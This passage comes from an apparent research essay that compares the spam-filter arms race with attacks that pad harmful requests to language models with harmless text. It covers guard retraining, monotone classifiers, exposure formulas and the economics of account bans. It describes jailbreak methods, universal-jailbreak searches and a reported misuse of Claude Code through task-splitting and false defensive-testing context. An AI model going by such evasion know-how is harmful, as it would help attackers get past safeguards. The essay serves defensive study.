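| Consistency on harmless prompts only | 31.5% | Not given here |

Ordinary training stopped the attack equally well but made the model refuse far more safe prompts, though that figure varied between training runs. The training prompts also had to include harmful requests, as the last row shows, but training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse more than a third of ordinary harmless instructions. On a smaller model, every kind of training raised refusals of safe prompts.

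The protection carried over to some other changes. Eight random character substitutions raised the share of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5% in the model without consistency training, but to no more than 1% in the models with it. Against an attack that adds text to the request, training for output consistency made two of the three models more vulnerable, while matching the activations at the end of the prompt helped all three. However, matching activations lowered the two smaller models' accuracy on general benchmarks more than the other methods did.

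Wolf and colleagues didn't test harmless padding, and their justification for consistency doesn't fully apply to it. Dividing the same text differently can't change the right response because it adds no information, but padding does add information. A random encyclopedia article in front of a request is almost certainly irrelevant, while a description of the user's job may be relevant. A developer who trains for consistency under padding therefore has to decide which kinds of text the model should ignore.

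### When harmless text is evidence

A monotone classifier that flags a passage must also flag every longer text that contains it. If it flags a threat, it must flag both a news report that quotes the threat and a request to help a moderator assess it. If it flags attack code, it must flag a security lecture that includes the code and explains how to defend against it. People have good reasons to ask about all of these, and the surrounding text often distinguishes them from someone who means harm.

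Even a single word can be evidence that a request is harmless. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts blowing up a house with blowing up a balloon. A monotone classifier can allow the balloon request only if "blow up" isn't enough to flag a request by itself, so "house" has to supply the rest of the evidence for flagging the other one. An ordinary classifier can lower the score for the word "balloon".

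Kim and Kim's experiments show that a model that reacts to risky wording can refuse many safe prompts without becoming much safer. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on refusals that opened with a stock phrase and then gave a reason, it properly answered only 39% of a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When they removed the stock phrase and kept the reason, it answered 71%. With reasons that named the specific request, it answered 80%. Its compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly, from 2% to between 4% and 5% on two test sets.

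But innocent context loses its value as evidence if attackers can copy it. Suppose 40% of legitimate users who ask a certain security question mention a course, and 2% of malicious users do. Naive Bayes then gives a mention the weight $\log(0.02/0.40)$, or about −3.0. If malicious users mention a course as often as legitimate ones do, the weight becomes zero. If all malicious users mention one, the weight rises to about +0.9, and the mention becomes evidence of harm. A non-negative classifier is therefore the right choice when attackers include such context at least as often as legitimate users do, but it discards useful information when they include it less often.

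This suggests where a developer could reasonably use a monotone verdict. Instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, so ignoring a claim about a university course loses little. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff for biology when it launched Fable 5. Ignoring context also does less harm when a flagged request gets a closer check or an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. An attacker could still mislead a closer check that considers context, but padding can no longer keep the request from reaching that check.

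In cybersecurity, translation and content moderation, legitimate requests regularly contain material that looks harmful on its own. A strictly monotone refusal would reject many of these requests. A developer could instead rely on evidence from outside the prompt, such as a verified account at a security company, which is harder to fake than a sentence about a course. But attackers can sometimes fake outside evidence too. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted digital certificates, then used them to sign malware. Its monotone classifiers ignore the certificates.

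## How often must a defence be retrained?

Segment scoring and monotone classifiers make padding less effective, but some attacks still get past them, and a developer can retrain the defence on those. Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining the only remedy they knew of, and Graham-Cumming recommended it in 2006, along with giving spammers no feedback. How often a defence needs retraining depends on how quickly attackers change their methods and how long the defender takes to respond.

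### Retraining on padded spam

Good words stop working when spammers overuse them, because the messages used to retrain the filter then contain those words in spam as well as in legitimate mail. To test this, Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded the spam in one half with good words found by their active attacks, added this half to the 500,000 original training messages, and retrained the filters. They then attacked the retrained filters using the other half.

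Before retraining, the padding had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. After retraining, both filters blocked within 1.4% of what they had blocked before the attack, and they did just as well on unpadded spam. Maxent had been much easier to defeat than naive Bayes but recovered as fully, so it depends more on frequent retraining.

Five thousand messages would hardly change a filter trained on half a million, so Lowd and Meek put up to 100 copies of each in the training data. Suppose the original data are half spam, and "meeting" appears in 1% of the spam and 5% of the legitimate mail. In naive Bayes its weight is $\log(0.01/0.05)$, or about −1.6. If the new messages include 2,500 spam messages and 5% of these contain "meeting", adding them once changes the weight only to −1.57. Adding 100 copies changes it to −0.5. But any poisoned message among them is then also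 counted 100 times.

The result somewhat overstates how well retraining works, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on the test messages. They also seem to have attacked the retrained filters with the old word lists instead of searching for new words. They said they assumed, and hoped, that a filter could be retrained faster than spammers could find new lists.

Webb and colleagues similarly improved accuracy on camouflaged spam by training their filters on a collection that was half normal mail and half camouflaged messages, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam.

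### The same words again

Jorgensen and colleagues added good words to half the training spam, varying the number from 10 to 50, then tested the filters on mail in which half the spam contained up to 500. Adding 10 words in training raised logistic regression's recall under the strongest attack by 32%, from 0.57 to about 0.75. If the filter still caught unpadded spam at the old rate, it now caught about half the padded messages instead of 15%.

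Naive Bayes and the support vector machine improved by similar proportions. Split-term, the method that puts spammy and innocent words in separate segments, got 5.5% worse but remained the best. Once the training spam contained more than 30 good words per message, padded spam was more likely to be caught than plain spam.

Training on spam padded with 10 words could protect against 500 in the test because the filter had already seen almost all the words that the attacker would use. The words came from a single list of 1,000, and each training batch had about 3,300 messages. If half of these were spam, padding half the spam with 10 words each would add more than 8,000 words, enough for nearly every word on the list to appear several times.

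Jorgensen and colleagues stress twice that retraining works only if the new attacks contain the same good words as the training spam. In their most extreme test, they added every good word the filter used to all the spam in both training and test. This attack had reduced logistic regression's recall to 0.057 when the training spam was unpadded. After training on padded spam, only naive Bayes was affected. The padding had become an almost perfect sign of spam, so we can infer little from this result about how the filters would handle a different list of good words.

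### How long is a defence out of date?

From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) ran public tests that gave spam filters messages in order of arrival. After classifying each message, a filter received the correct label and could learn from it before the next one. This method, called online learning, lets a filter respond to an attack with almost no delay. Real users take time to label their mail, and many never do, so TREC also ran tests with delayed labels. Jorgensen and colleagues used mail from the 2006 tests but trained their filter on one batch and tested it on the next. By the end of a batch, their filter was about 3,300 messages out of date.

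Even with immediate labels, a filter may need many examples to adapt. In the example above, "meeting" becomes neutral once it is as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A personal filter trained on 2,000 spams would need about 85 padded messages containing the word before that happened. A filter trained on 250,000 would need about 10,500, unless it gave recent mail more weight. But a shared filter receives far more reports, so it may still adapt sooner.

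For a defence that developers retrain in batches, the delay is the time it takes to notice an attack, label examples, train a new version, and test and deploy it. If a new style of padding appears every $T$ days and the whole response takes $D$ days, the defence is exposed for this share of the time:

$$\text{exposure} = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{T}\right)$$

If a new style appears every 14 days and the defence takes 3 days to respond, it is exposed 3/14 of the time, or about a fifth. If a new style appeared every 3 days, the defence would never be up to date.

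Faster training may not help much. Suppose the 3 days consist of 30 hours to notice the attack, 24 to label examples, 6 to train, and 12 to test and deploy. Halving the training time lowers exposure only from 21.4% to 20.5%, while halving the time to notice the attack lowers it to 17%.

The formula assumes that new styles arrive on a fixed schedule and that retraining stops each one completely. But an attacker has no reason to change a style that still works. If they start looking for a new one only when the old one fails, and the search takes $S$ days, the exposure is

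$$\frac{D}{D+S}$$

If the defender takes 3 days to respond to each new attack and the attacker takes 11 days to find the next one, the defence is exposed about a fifth of the time. If the attacker needs only one day, the defence is exposed three quarters of the time, and still half the time if the defender also responds in one day. A defender can therefore gain as much by making new attacks harder to find as by retraining faster.

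Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of how long the search takes. They paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. Against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, participants found four that got the model to answer all the test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. These took an average of 27 hours each to find. Against a classifier that read the answer together with the request, participants found one, which took 100 hours. If the defender needed 24 hours to respond, exposure would be 47% in the first case and 19% in the second. Real attackers might take less time, because many can search at once and share what they find.

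### Learning from a few jailbreaks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a guard model could learn from machine-written variants of only a few attacks. Huang and colleagues later poisoned this method. The test covered six jailbreak strategies and used Llama Guard 2 to protect three language models, including GPT-4o. The training data also included ordinary chatbot queries.

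After the guard trained on variants of one example per strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. The success rate of attacks using altered versions of the strategies, which the guard had not seen, fell by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary queries increased only slightly.

Much of the guard's protection came from training on variants of the attacks. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants of each strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the altered ones. Similarly, a spam filter trained on one list of good words may miss spam that uses a different list.

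This is better evidence than the spam experiments provide that retraining can carry over to new versions of an attack. But the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may design attacks around it, and assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if the guard missed it.

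Rapid response also suits some harms better than others. A spam filter that is exposed a fifth of the time may be tolerable, because each missed message does little harm. Peng and colleagues point out that retraining after an attack may be inadequate if a single answer can cause great harm. An attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying until a gap appears.

### Updating a guard in production

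Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that retrains a guard model at Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. Staff used to update the guard by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat. The automated system takes about 16:

- Staff spend 2 hours confirming the threat and preparing examples.
- Language models spend 5 hours writing about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
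- The system spends 3 hours checking the examples and choosing which to keep.
- Training the guard, which has 1.7 billion parameters, takes 6 hours on eight high-end processors.

Some updates need another round of training, which brings the total to 24 hours. Over two months in 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in one language, which the models that wrote the examples handled poorly.

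Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days. A response time of 16 to 24 hours would leave the guard exposed to the newest threat between 17% and 25% of the time. At 40 to 90 hours, it would be exposed 42% to 94% of the time. Actual exposure would have been worse, because the staff could handle at most three or four new threats a month and would have fallen further behind. These estimates leave out the time before anyone notices a threat and the time a new version spends in release review.

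The table gives the guard's F1 score, in percent, on six of the threats just before and just after the update aimed at each one.

| Threat, in order of update | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
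| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update nearly solved the problem it targeted but helped much less against later threats. The score for mathematical notation rose only from 58 to 69 over the five earlier updates, then to 97 after the update that targeted it. Retraining therefore kept the guard up to date with known attacks, but new attacks still required more retraining.

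The guard also kept what it had learned. Its score on classical Chinese was still 96.2 after the final update, and its scores on six general safety benchmarks rose or fell by less than half a point overall. Each update starts from the original base model and trains on all the examples kept so far. This should help prevent the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues saw in their simulated contest, where words counted as good again after spammers stopped using them.

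The six threats did not include padding with harmless text, and the system handles only a single request, alone or with one answer. The system shows how quickly a company can update a guard, but not whether such updates would stop refusal dilution.

### Noticing the attack

Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it can respond. If an attacker sends five requests a day and staff find every one, collecting the examples takes six days, much longer than the update. Staff can find examples sooner by testing the guard themselves or searching security forums, as Sangfor does.

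*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that automatically flags inputs unlike its training data and learns from them. It recognised 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and after a median of two updates it blocked all the attacks in the test. But when Ming and colleagues tested the method on their six threats, it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, which looked like ordinary text. A harmful request surrounded by encyclopedia articles may look ordinary too.

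Sangfor's own detector compares the meaning of each conversation with the training data and groups the unusual ones for staff to review. This method is better suited to finding new subjects than to finding padding, because a familiar request padded with familiar text might not be unusual.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and has several rapid response options with different trade-offs. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two government institutes with helping to test Anthropic's monitoring and rapid response. These documents show that Anthropic prepares for quick updates, but they give no response times to compare with Sangfor's.

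A developer can also generate attacks instead of waiting for them. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard continuously on jailbreaks from an automated attacker that keeps developing new ones. The guard caught an average of 95% of harmful inputs on nine benchmarks, more than any other guard tested. This could eliminate the delay in noticing an attack, but only for attacks the automated attacker finds before people do.

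### Update the guard or the model?

Retraining a guard is usually easier than retraining the model it protects. The guard is smaller and has only one task, so there is less to test afterwards. If an update goes wrong, the developer can return to the previous guard without changing the main model.

Changing the main model can make it easier to attack. After Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions and answers, the success rate of their attack, which changes how a prompt is divided into tokens, rose from 40% to 50%. When they instead trained the model to resist the attack, using ordinary examples of refusals and answers, the results depended partly on chance. Three training runs with the same method produced models that refused 23.5%, 9.2% and 11.0% of safe prompts. A developer therefore has to test each new version, even if the method worked last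 time.

Probes take even less compute to train, although long training inputs increase it considerably. But a probe reads the activations of a particular model, so replacing the model normally means training a new probe. A probe can still work after smaller changes. Wolf and colleagues trained one on the original model and used it unchanged after two kinds of consistency training. It recognised 92% of harmful prompts under attack after one kind and 98% after the other, compared with 32% before the training.

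Retraining on new examples can't fix every weakness in a guard. For example, an output classifier that never sees the request lacks the information to recognise some disguised answers. When Cunningham and colleagues switched to a classifier that reads both the request and the answer, they used their existing input classifier without training it specially for the new task.

Retraining the main model still has one advantage, which is that it can improve refusals even when no guard is running. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the company's guard.

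### The danger of training only on attacks

The examples that prompt an update are harmful, so a developer in a hurry might train on those alone. Wolf and colleagues tested this with consistency training, which teaches a model to copy its own original responses. The table shows how often the model then refused harmless requests.

| Prompts used in training | Ordinary instructions refused | Safe prompts that sound risky refused |
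|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Harmless only | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Harmful only | 46.5% | 61.4% |
| Both | 2.8% | 9.7% |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused almost half of ordinary instructions. It was learning to copy the original model's responses to those prompts, which were nearly all refusals, so it could do very well on the training data by refusing everything. Adding harmless prompts corrected this, because the model then also had to learn when to answer.

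The figures come from one training run on one model, and Wolf and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which misses some refusals. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Balancing the numbers of harmful and harmless examples is not always enough. Ming and colleagues found that a guard facing a new threat tends to make mistakes in one direction. Their original guard missed 57% of harmful gambling requests but flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests. Training only on the examples the guard got wrong or was unsure about would therefore give it mostly harmful examples for gambling and mostly harmless ones for role-play.

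For gambling, a guard trained on the difficult examples alone flagged 8.8% of harmless requests and missed 10.1% of harmful ones. Adding some easy examples, mostly of the kind the guard already handled well, reduced these rates to 1.5% and 1.1%. Using all 4,000 examples worked nearly as well but required more training.

The harmless examples also need to resemble the attack. When Sangfor's system learns a new disguise, it applies the same disguise to harmless requests so that the guard doesn't treat the disguise as a sign of harm. For refusal dilution, this would mean padding harmless requests with the same kinds of text as the harmful ones. A spam filter can treat a block of unrelated words as evidence of spam because few legitimate senders include one, but people often give language models long reports, articles and code for good reasons. A guard that saw such text only around harmful requests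 could learn to flag all of it, and a test on short harmless prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

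## What decided the contest between spammers and filters, and would it decide this one?

Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, yet by then most users saw little of it. A common explanation is that filters won because they became good enough at reading messages, and figures from Gmail seem to support this. Google says new protections built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, blocked about 100 million additional spam messages a day. Google (2023) also reports that RETVec, a new way of converting text into numbers, raised the detection rate of Gmail's spam classifier by 38% and cut its false positive rate by 19.4%.

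But the figures also suggest that reading the text was only part of the defence. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so if the 38% is a relative gain, the old classifier caught at most 72% of the spam in the comparison. Google says Gmail as a whole blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and credits its other protections as well as its classifiers. Either the RETVec comparison used unusually difficult mail, or other protections were stopping most of what the text classifier missed.

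### Which tricks died out

Each SpamAssassin rule looks for one sign of spam, so researchers can use the rules to track spammers' tricks over time. In 2006, Pu and Webb, who had also tested spam camouflaged with legitimate text, used the rules to see which tricks spammers had abandoned. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 spam messages collected between 2003 and 2007. The table shows how each pair classified the tricks.

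| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

About half the tricks died out in both studies, but the other rows differ a lot. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which could count a trick as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared. This makes extinction look more common than it was.

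What happened to a trick once filters began to look for it is more informative. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. The table shows how common some signs of spam were before and after the release of the first version that detected them.

| Sign of spam | Before | After |
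|---|---|---|
| Badly forged Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer named after its numerical address | 2% | 9% |

Spammers could correct an invalid date with almost no effort. A name built from a numerical address is typical of a home internet connection, so it often means the spam came from somebody's hijacked computer. To remove that sign, spammers would have had to change how they sent their mail. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though, because they could also have easily stopped using illegal characters or drug names.

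Some spammers may not have been trying very hard. For about 60% of spam in 2010, the newest of six SpamAssassin versions was the best detector, while older versions did better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues conclude that filters face many opponents at different stages of development, and that a filter built only for the latest tricks may stop catching old ones.

Hotmail's experience was similar. One way of disguising letters in a message's formatting code appeared in 5% of its spam in 2003 but had vanished by 2004, after filters learned to spot it. Another disguise, which was harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%. Some new filtering techniques worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted within a week of the techniques being deployed. In the TREC tests, filters did about equally well on old and new spam. Text filters had forced spammers to keep changing, but the spam wasn't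 clearly getting easier or harder to catch.

### Judging the sender

A filter can classify a message by its sender instead of its text. Georgia Tech quotes Nick Feamster, then a computing professor there, as saying that content filters were "fighting a losing battle" because spammers could change their text so easily. He suggested using network properties instead, which are harder to change.

The simplest method is a blocklist of the internet addresses that have sent spam. In spring 2008, researchers measured how well this worked by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Of the 40,864 computers whose delivery reports they saw, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

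Mail servers accepted only about 24% of Storm's pharmacy advertisements. Some of the others had gone to invalid addresses, but many servers also refused mail from blocklisted senders. Hotmail rejected most of Storm's spam, whereas Gmail accepted a lot of it and sorted it into the junk folder. In the researchers' test accounts, no pharmacy spam reached the Hotmail inbox, and about one message in 15,000 reached the Gmail inbox. At least against this campaign, a provider could therefore keep nearly all the spam out of inboxes by refusing most of it before sorting.

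A spammer can get around a blocklist by switching to a new address, but not by padding the message. Providers typically updated their lists every hour, and some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Renting a hijacked computer could cost as little as $3 a month. Blocklists also blocked innocent senders who shared a spammer's address or inherited it. Lists of sender names were even easier to defeat because, as Carpinter and Hunt note, a spammer could fake the name in each mailing.

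Authentication makes it harder to fake the sender. Three standards work together:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain shown to the reader matches one verified by SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

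None of these standards shows that a message is wanted. When a related standard, Sender ID, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating them correctly. But once a receiver can verify a domain, it can keep a record of the mail that domain sends. Spammers who use their own domain then damage its reputation, and they can't easily exploit the reputation of someone else's.

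The largest mailbox providers now require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends it 5,000 or more messages a day to use all three standards, offer an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed for Outlook.com in 2025. The limit on reports is particularly relevant to padding, because the people who report a message have seen the advertisement and can ignore the harmless text around it.

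### What a spam message earned

Spammers stop when spam no longer pays. In Carpinter and Hunt's example, a spammer advertises a $50 product to 200 million addresses, 0.001% of the recipients buy it, and the spammer earns $25,000 from a 25% commission.

The Storm researchers measured the actual rate. They changed the links in some of the botnet's messages so that recipients who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites. This is what happened to 26 days of pharmacy spam:

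| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the copied site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The Storm campaign made only 28 sales, one for every 12.4 million messages. That rate is about 120 times lower than in Carpinter and Hunt's example, and their spammer would have earned about $200 at it. With so few sales, chance alone could have changed the result by a third or more, and other campaigns may have done better, but the difference is still very large.

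The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. Hiring a spammer cost just under $80 per million, so the campaign would have lost money at that price. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid only for running the botnet. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity and that the whole campaign earned roughly $7,000 a day.

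In general, an attack makes money when

$$s \cdot v > c$$

where $s$ is the probability that one attempt succeeds, $v$ is what a success is worth to the attacker, and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. When the profit margin is this small, imperfect defences can be enough, especially together. Suppose blocklists stop half of the messages, a text filter stops 80% of the rest, and trouble with payments halves the sales from those that get through. The spammer's income falls to $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 5% of what it was, while the cost of sending stays the same.

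### Pressure on payments

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam, traced the websites behind them, and made more than 100 purchases. They measured the damage from losing a resource as the cost of replacing it plus the income lost in the meantime.

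Closing websites did little damage by this measure, because a new domain could cost less than $1 and hosting started at about $30 a month. But just three banks handled the card payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Opening a new merchant account took at least five days, even through a middleman, who could keep some of the merchant's money if problems arose. Few banks would knowingly accept such business, and most Western customers paid through Visa or Mastercard.

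Brand owners could act on this by buying a counterfeit product, seeing which bank took the payment, and complaining to the card network. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that such companies might do more against this trade than stricter laws would. Researchers tracked 48 merchant accounts that drew complaints and 185 that did not. They recorded what happened to the seller after each account stopped working:

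| Next purchase from the seller | After a complaint | No complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints therefore forced many sellers to change banks but rarely put one out of business. Changing banks could still be expensive, since a seller might lose more than $1 million in deposits. Sellers of pirated software suffered most. Brand owners pursued every new account these sellers opened, and in late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs that paid spammers to advertise such software had closed.

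Pharmacy sellers tried to identify the investigators among their customers. Some began to telephone buyers or ask for photo identification, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. The sellers were turning away real customers to avoid a few test purchases, much as an overcautious filter blocks legitimate mail.

Efforts to cut off sellers' payments have continued. The IACC says that *RogueBlock*, its programme for reporting counterfeiters to payment companies, has led to the closure of more than 5,000 merchant accounts since 2012, affecting over 200,000 websites. Some of these sellers presumably opened new accounts, as the pharmacies had done.

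No experiment shows how much of the decline in spam reaching inboxes was due to text filters and how much to these other measures. Text filters made spammers keep changing their wording and reduced the amount of spam people saw. The other measures made spammers replace addresses, domains and bank accounts, which cost more than new words. This evidence doesn't fit the idea that better classifiers won by themselves.

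### Padding is still in use

Spammers kept adding harmless text to their messages, which suggests that better classifiers did not defeat good word attacks. By 2007, some were putting the whole advertisement in a picture and surrounding it with innocent words for the filter to read. More recently, Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes widespread use of hidden text salting, which adds text that recipients can't see. The added text may be single characters, whole paragraphs or comments in the message's code. Cisco Talos considers the technique a substantial challenge even for advanced filters that use machine learning.

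Hidden text is also evidence that a message is spam, because it is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. A filter can look for hidden text or try to score only the text a reader would see. Neither method would help with a padded request to a chatbot, because the padding is in plain view and may be a real document the user wants the model to read.

Newer text classifiers are still vulnerable to other disguises. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite an experiment in which small spelling changes cut a neural network's accuracy on Enron mail from 99% to 40%. They also warn that spam written by a language model can read like ordinary human writing. Such spam may get past a text filter more easily, but the spammer still needs a trusted domain and a bank willing to handle the payments.

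### How misuse of language models differs

The anti-spam measures worked by making spamming less profitable. The table compares spamming with attempts to misuse a hosted language model, one that runs on its provider's computers.

| | Spam | Misuse of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Less than a hundredth of a cent | Little to send a prompt, but sometimes many hours to find one that works |
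| Attempts needed | Millions for each sale | Sometimes only one |
| Identity | Anyone with a mail server can send | The provider can require an account |
| Feedback | Only through test accounts | An answer or a refusal, usually within seconds |
| Updates | The mailbox provider can update its filter for everyone | The provider can update its safeguards for everyone, but not for copies of published weights |
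| Loss from one success | About a second of somebody's time | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe |

The number of attempts matters because volume exposes spammers. A computer that sends thousands of messages soon appears on a blocklist, and a domain that sends millions collects complaints. Some misuse of language models also needs volume, such as running romance scams or writing fake reviews. But someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions may need only one successful conversation, which leaves the provider little to detect afterwards.

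The search for a working prompt can be more visible. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, finding a universal jailbreak took 27 hours or more on average. A search that long usually produces many refusals, so a provider that reviews an account's whole history has a good chance of noticing it. Attackers can avoid this if they can search on a similar model elsewhere, or if somebody has already shared a working prompt. The long search then has to happen only once, and each further use takes almost no effort.

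Published weights are the largest difference between the two contests. A mailbox provider controls every message that reaches its users, so a spammer can't avoid its rules by choosing another filter. Someone who downloads a language model can run it without an account, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer releases a safer version. Levchenko and colleagues considered payments the weak point of the spam business because spammers had few alternatives to a handful of banks. An attacker with a suitable downloaded model always has an alternative to hosted models. Restrictions on hosted models therefore protect mainly against uses that need abilities the downloadable models lack.

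### Reputation for accounts

Providers of hosted models can adapt each of the measures used against untrustworthy email senders. They can ban accounts, much as spam filters block addresses on a blocklist, and verify users' identities, much as filters authenticate domains. They can also treat an account's past behaviour as its reputation. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can refuse flagged users more readily.

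Banning an account achieves little if the attacker can easily open another, just as closing a spammer's domain achieved little when a new one cost $1. Suppose a provider's safeguards miss 0.1% of harmful attempts, and it bans an account after catching ten. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker needs about 700 attempts, and so about 70 accounts, for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $350, but if each one requires a different identity document, the attacker would need 70 documents.

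This example assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts. It still shows that bans and refusals strengthen each other, because an attacker who is only refused can keep trying, and bans work only if the safeguards catch enough attempts to identify the account.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document to use its most advanced models through its API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes a verified account harder to replace than an unverified one, so it is more like a spammer's merchant account than a domain.

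Verification, like email authentication, confirms who somebody is but not what they intend. Spammers authenticated their own domains, and an attacker may use a stolen document or take over a trusted account. Some harmless users will lack the right document or won't want to give it to a chatbot company. A mistaken ban harms a user more than a mistaken refusal, because it blocks the whole service instead of a single answer.

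Reviewing activity across conversations can reveal harm that isn't apparent from any single request. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. As in refusal dilution, harmless-looking context hid a harmful purpose.

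Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in September, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them. A review of the operation's wider pattern stopped it after the model's refusals had not, but by then the attackers had succeeded against a small number of their targets. The operation was also large and lasted long enough for Anthropic to notice it, and a short one might have left too little evidence.

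### Can a defence succeed by making attacks unprofitable?

Layered measures may well do for language models what they did for email. Much misuse is a business, and the condition $s \cdot v > c$ applies to a scammer as it did to Storm's operators. A scam that earns $50 per success isn't worth $350 in banned accounts. Unlike early mail providers, a model provider can require an account, see every request sent to its service and often see how the user pays. It can slow or restrict a suspicious account without having to decide from one message whether the user is guilty. If many attackers are as slow to adapt as the spammers whom Guerra and colleagues observed, even known defences will stop a large share of them.

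The case against relying on this is that the people with the most dangerous aims may not care about profit. If somebody values a successful attack at millions of dollars, or wants it for ideological reasons, $350 won't deter them, and neither will 70 stolen documents if they can get them. The provider also has to consider the harm from the attacks that succeed. If $N$ is the number of attempts and $L$ is the average harm from a success, the expected harm is

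$$N \cdot s \cdot L$$

In the earlier example, a service that misses 0.1% of a million harmful attempts lets 1,000 succeed. If these are spam messages that each take a second to delete, users lose about 17 minutes in total. If even one gives somebody the help they needed to start an epidemic, low average harm across the other 999 does not offset it. Gmail's 99.9% success rate, which is excellent for spam, would therefore be poor for requests of this kind.

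Which argument is stronger depends on the type of misuse. The spam record is encouraging for fraud, bulk propaganda and other misuse that needs volume, where a provider can reasonably aim to make attacks too expensive to continue. It is much less encouraging for a single answer that could cause mass casualties. Account checks still help because they slow the attacker down and give the provider more chances to notice the search. But an attacker who doesn't need to make money has no reason to stop when the attack loses money, so the safeguards on the dangerous answer have to be far more reliable than any spam filter has needed to be.
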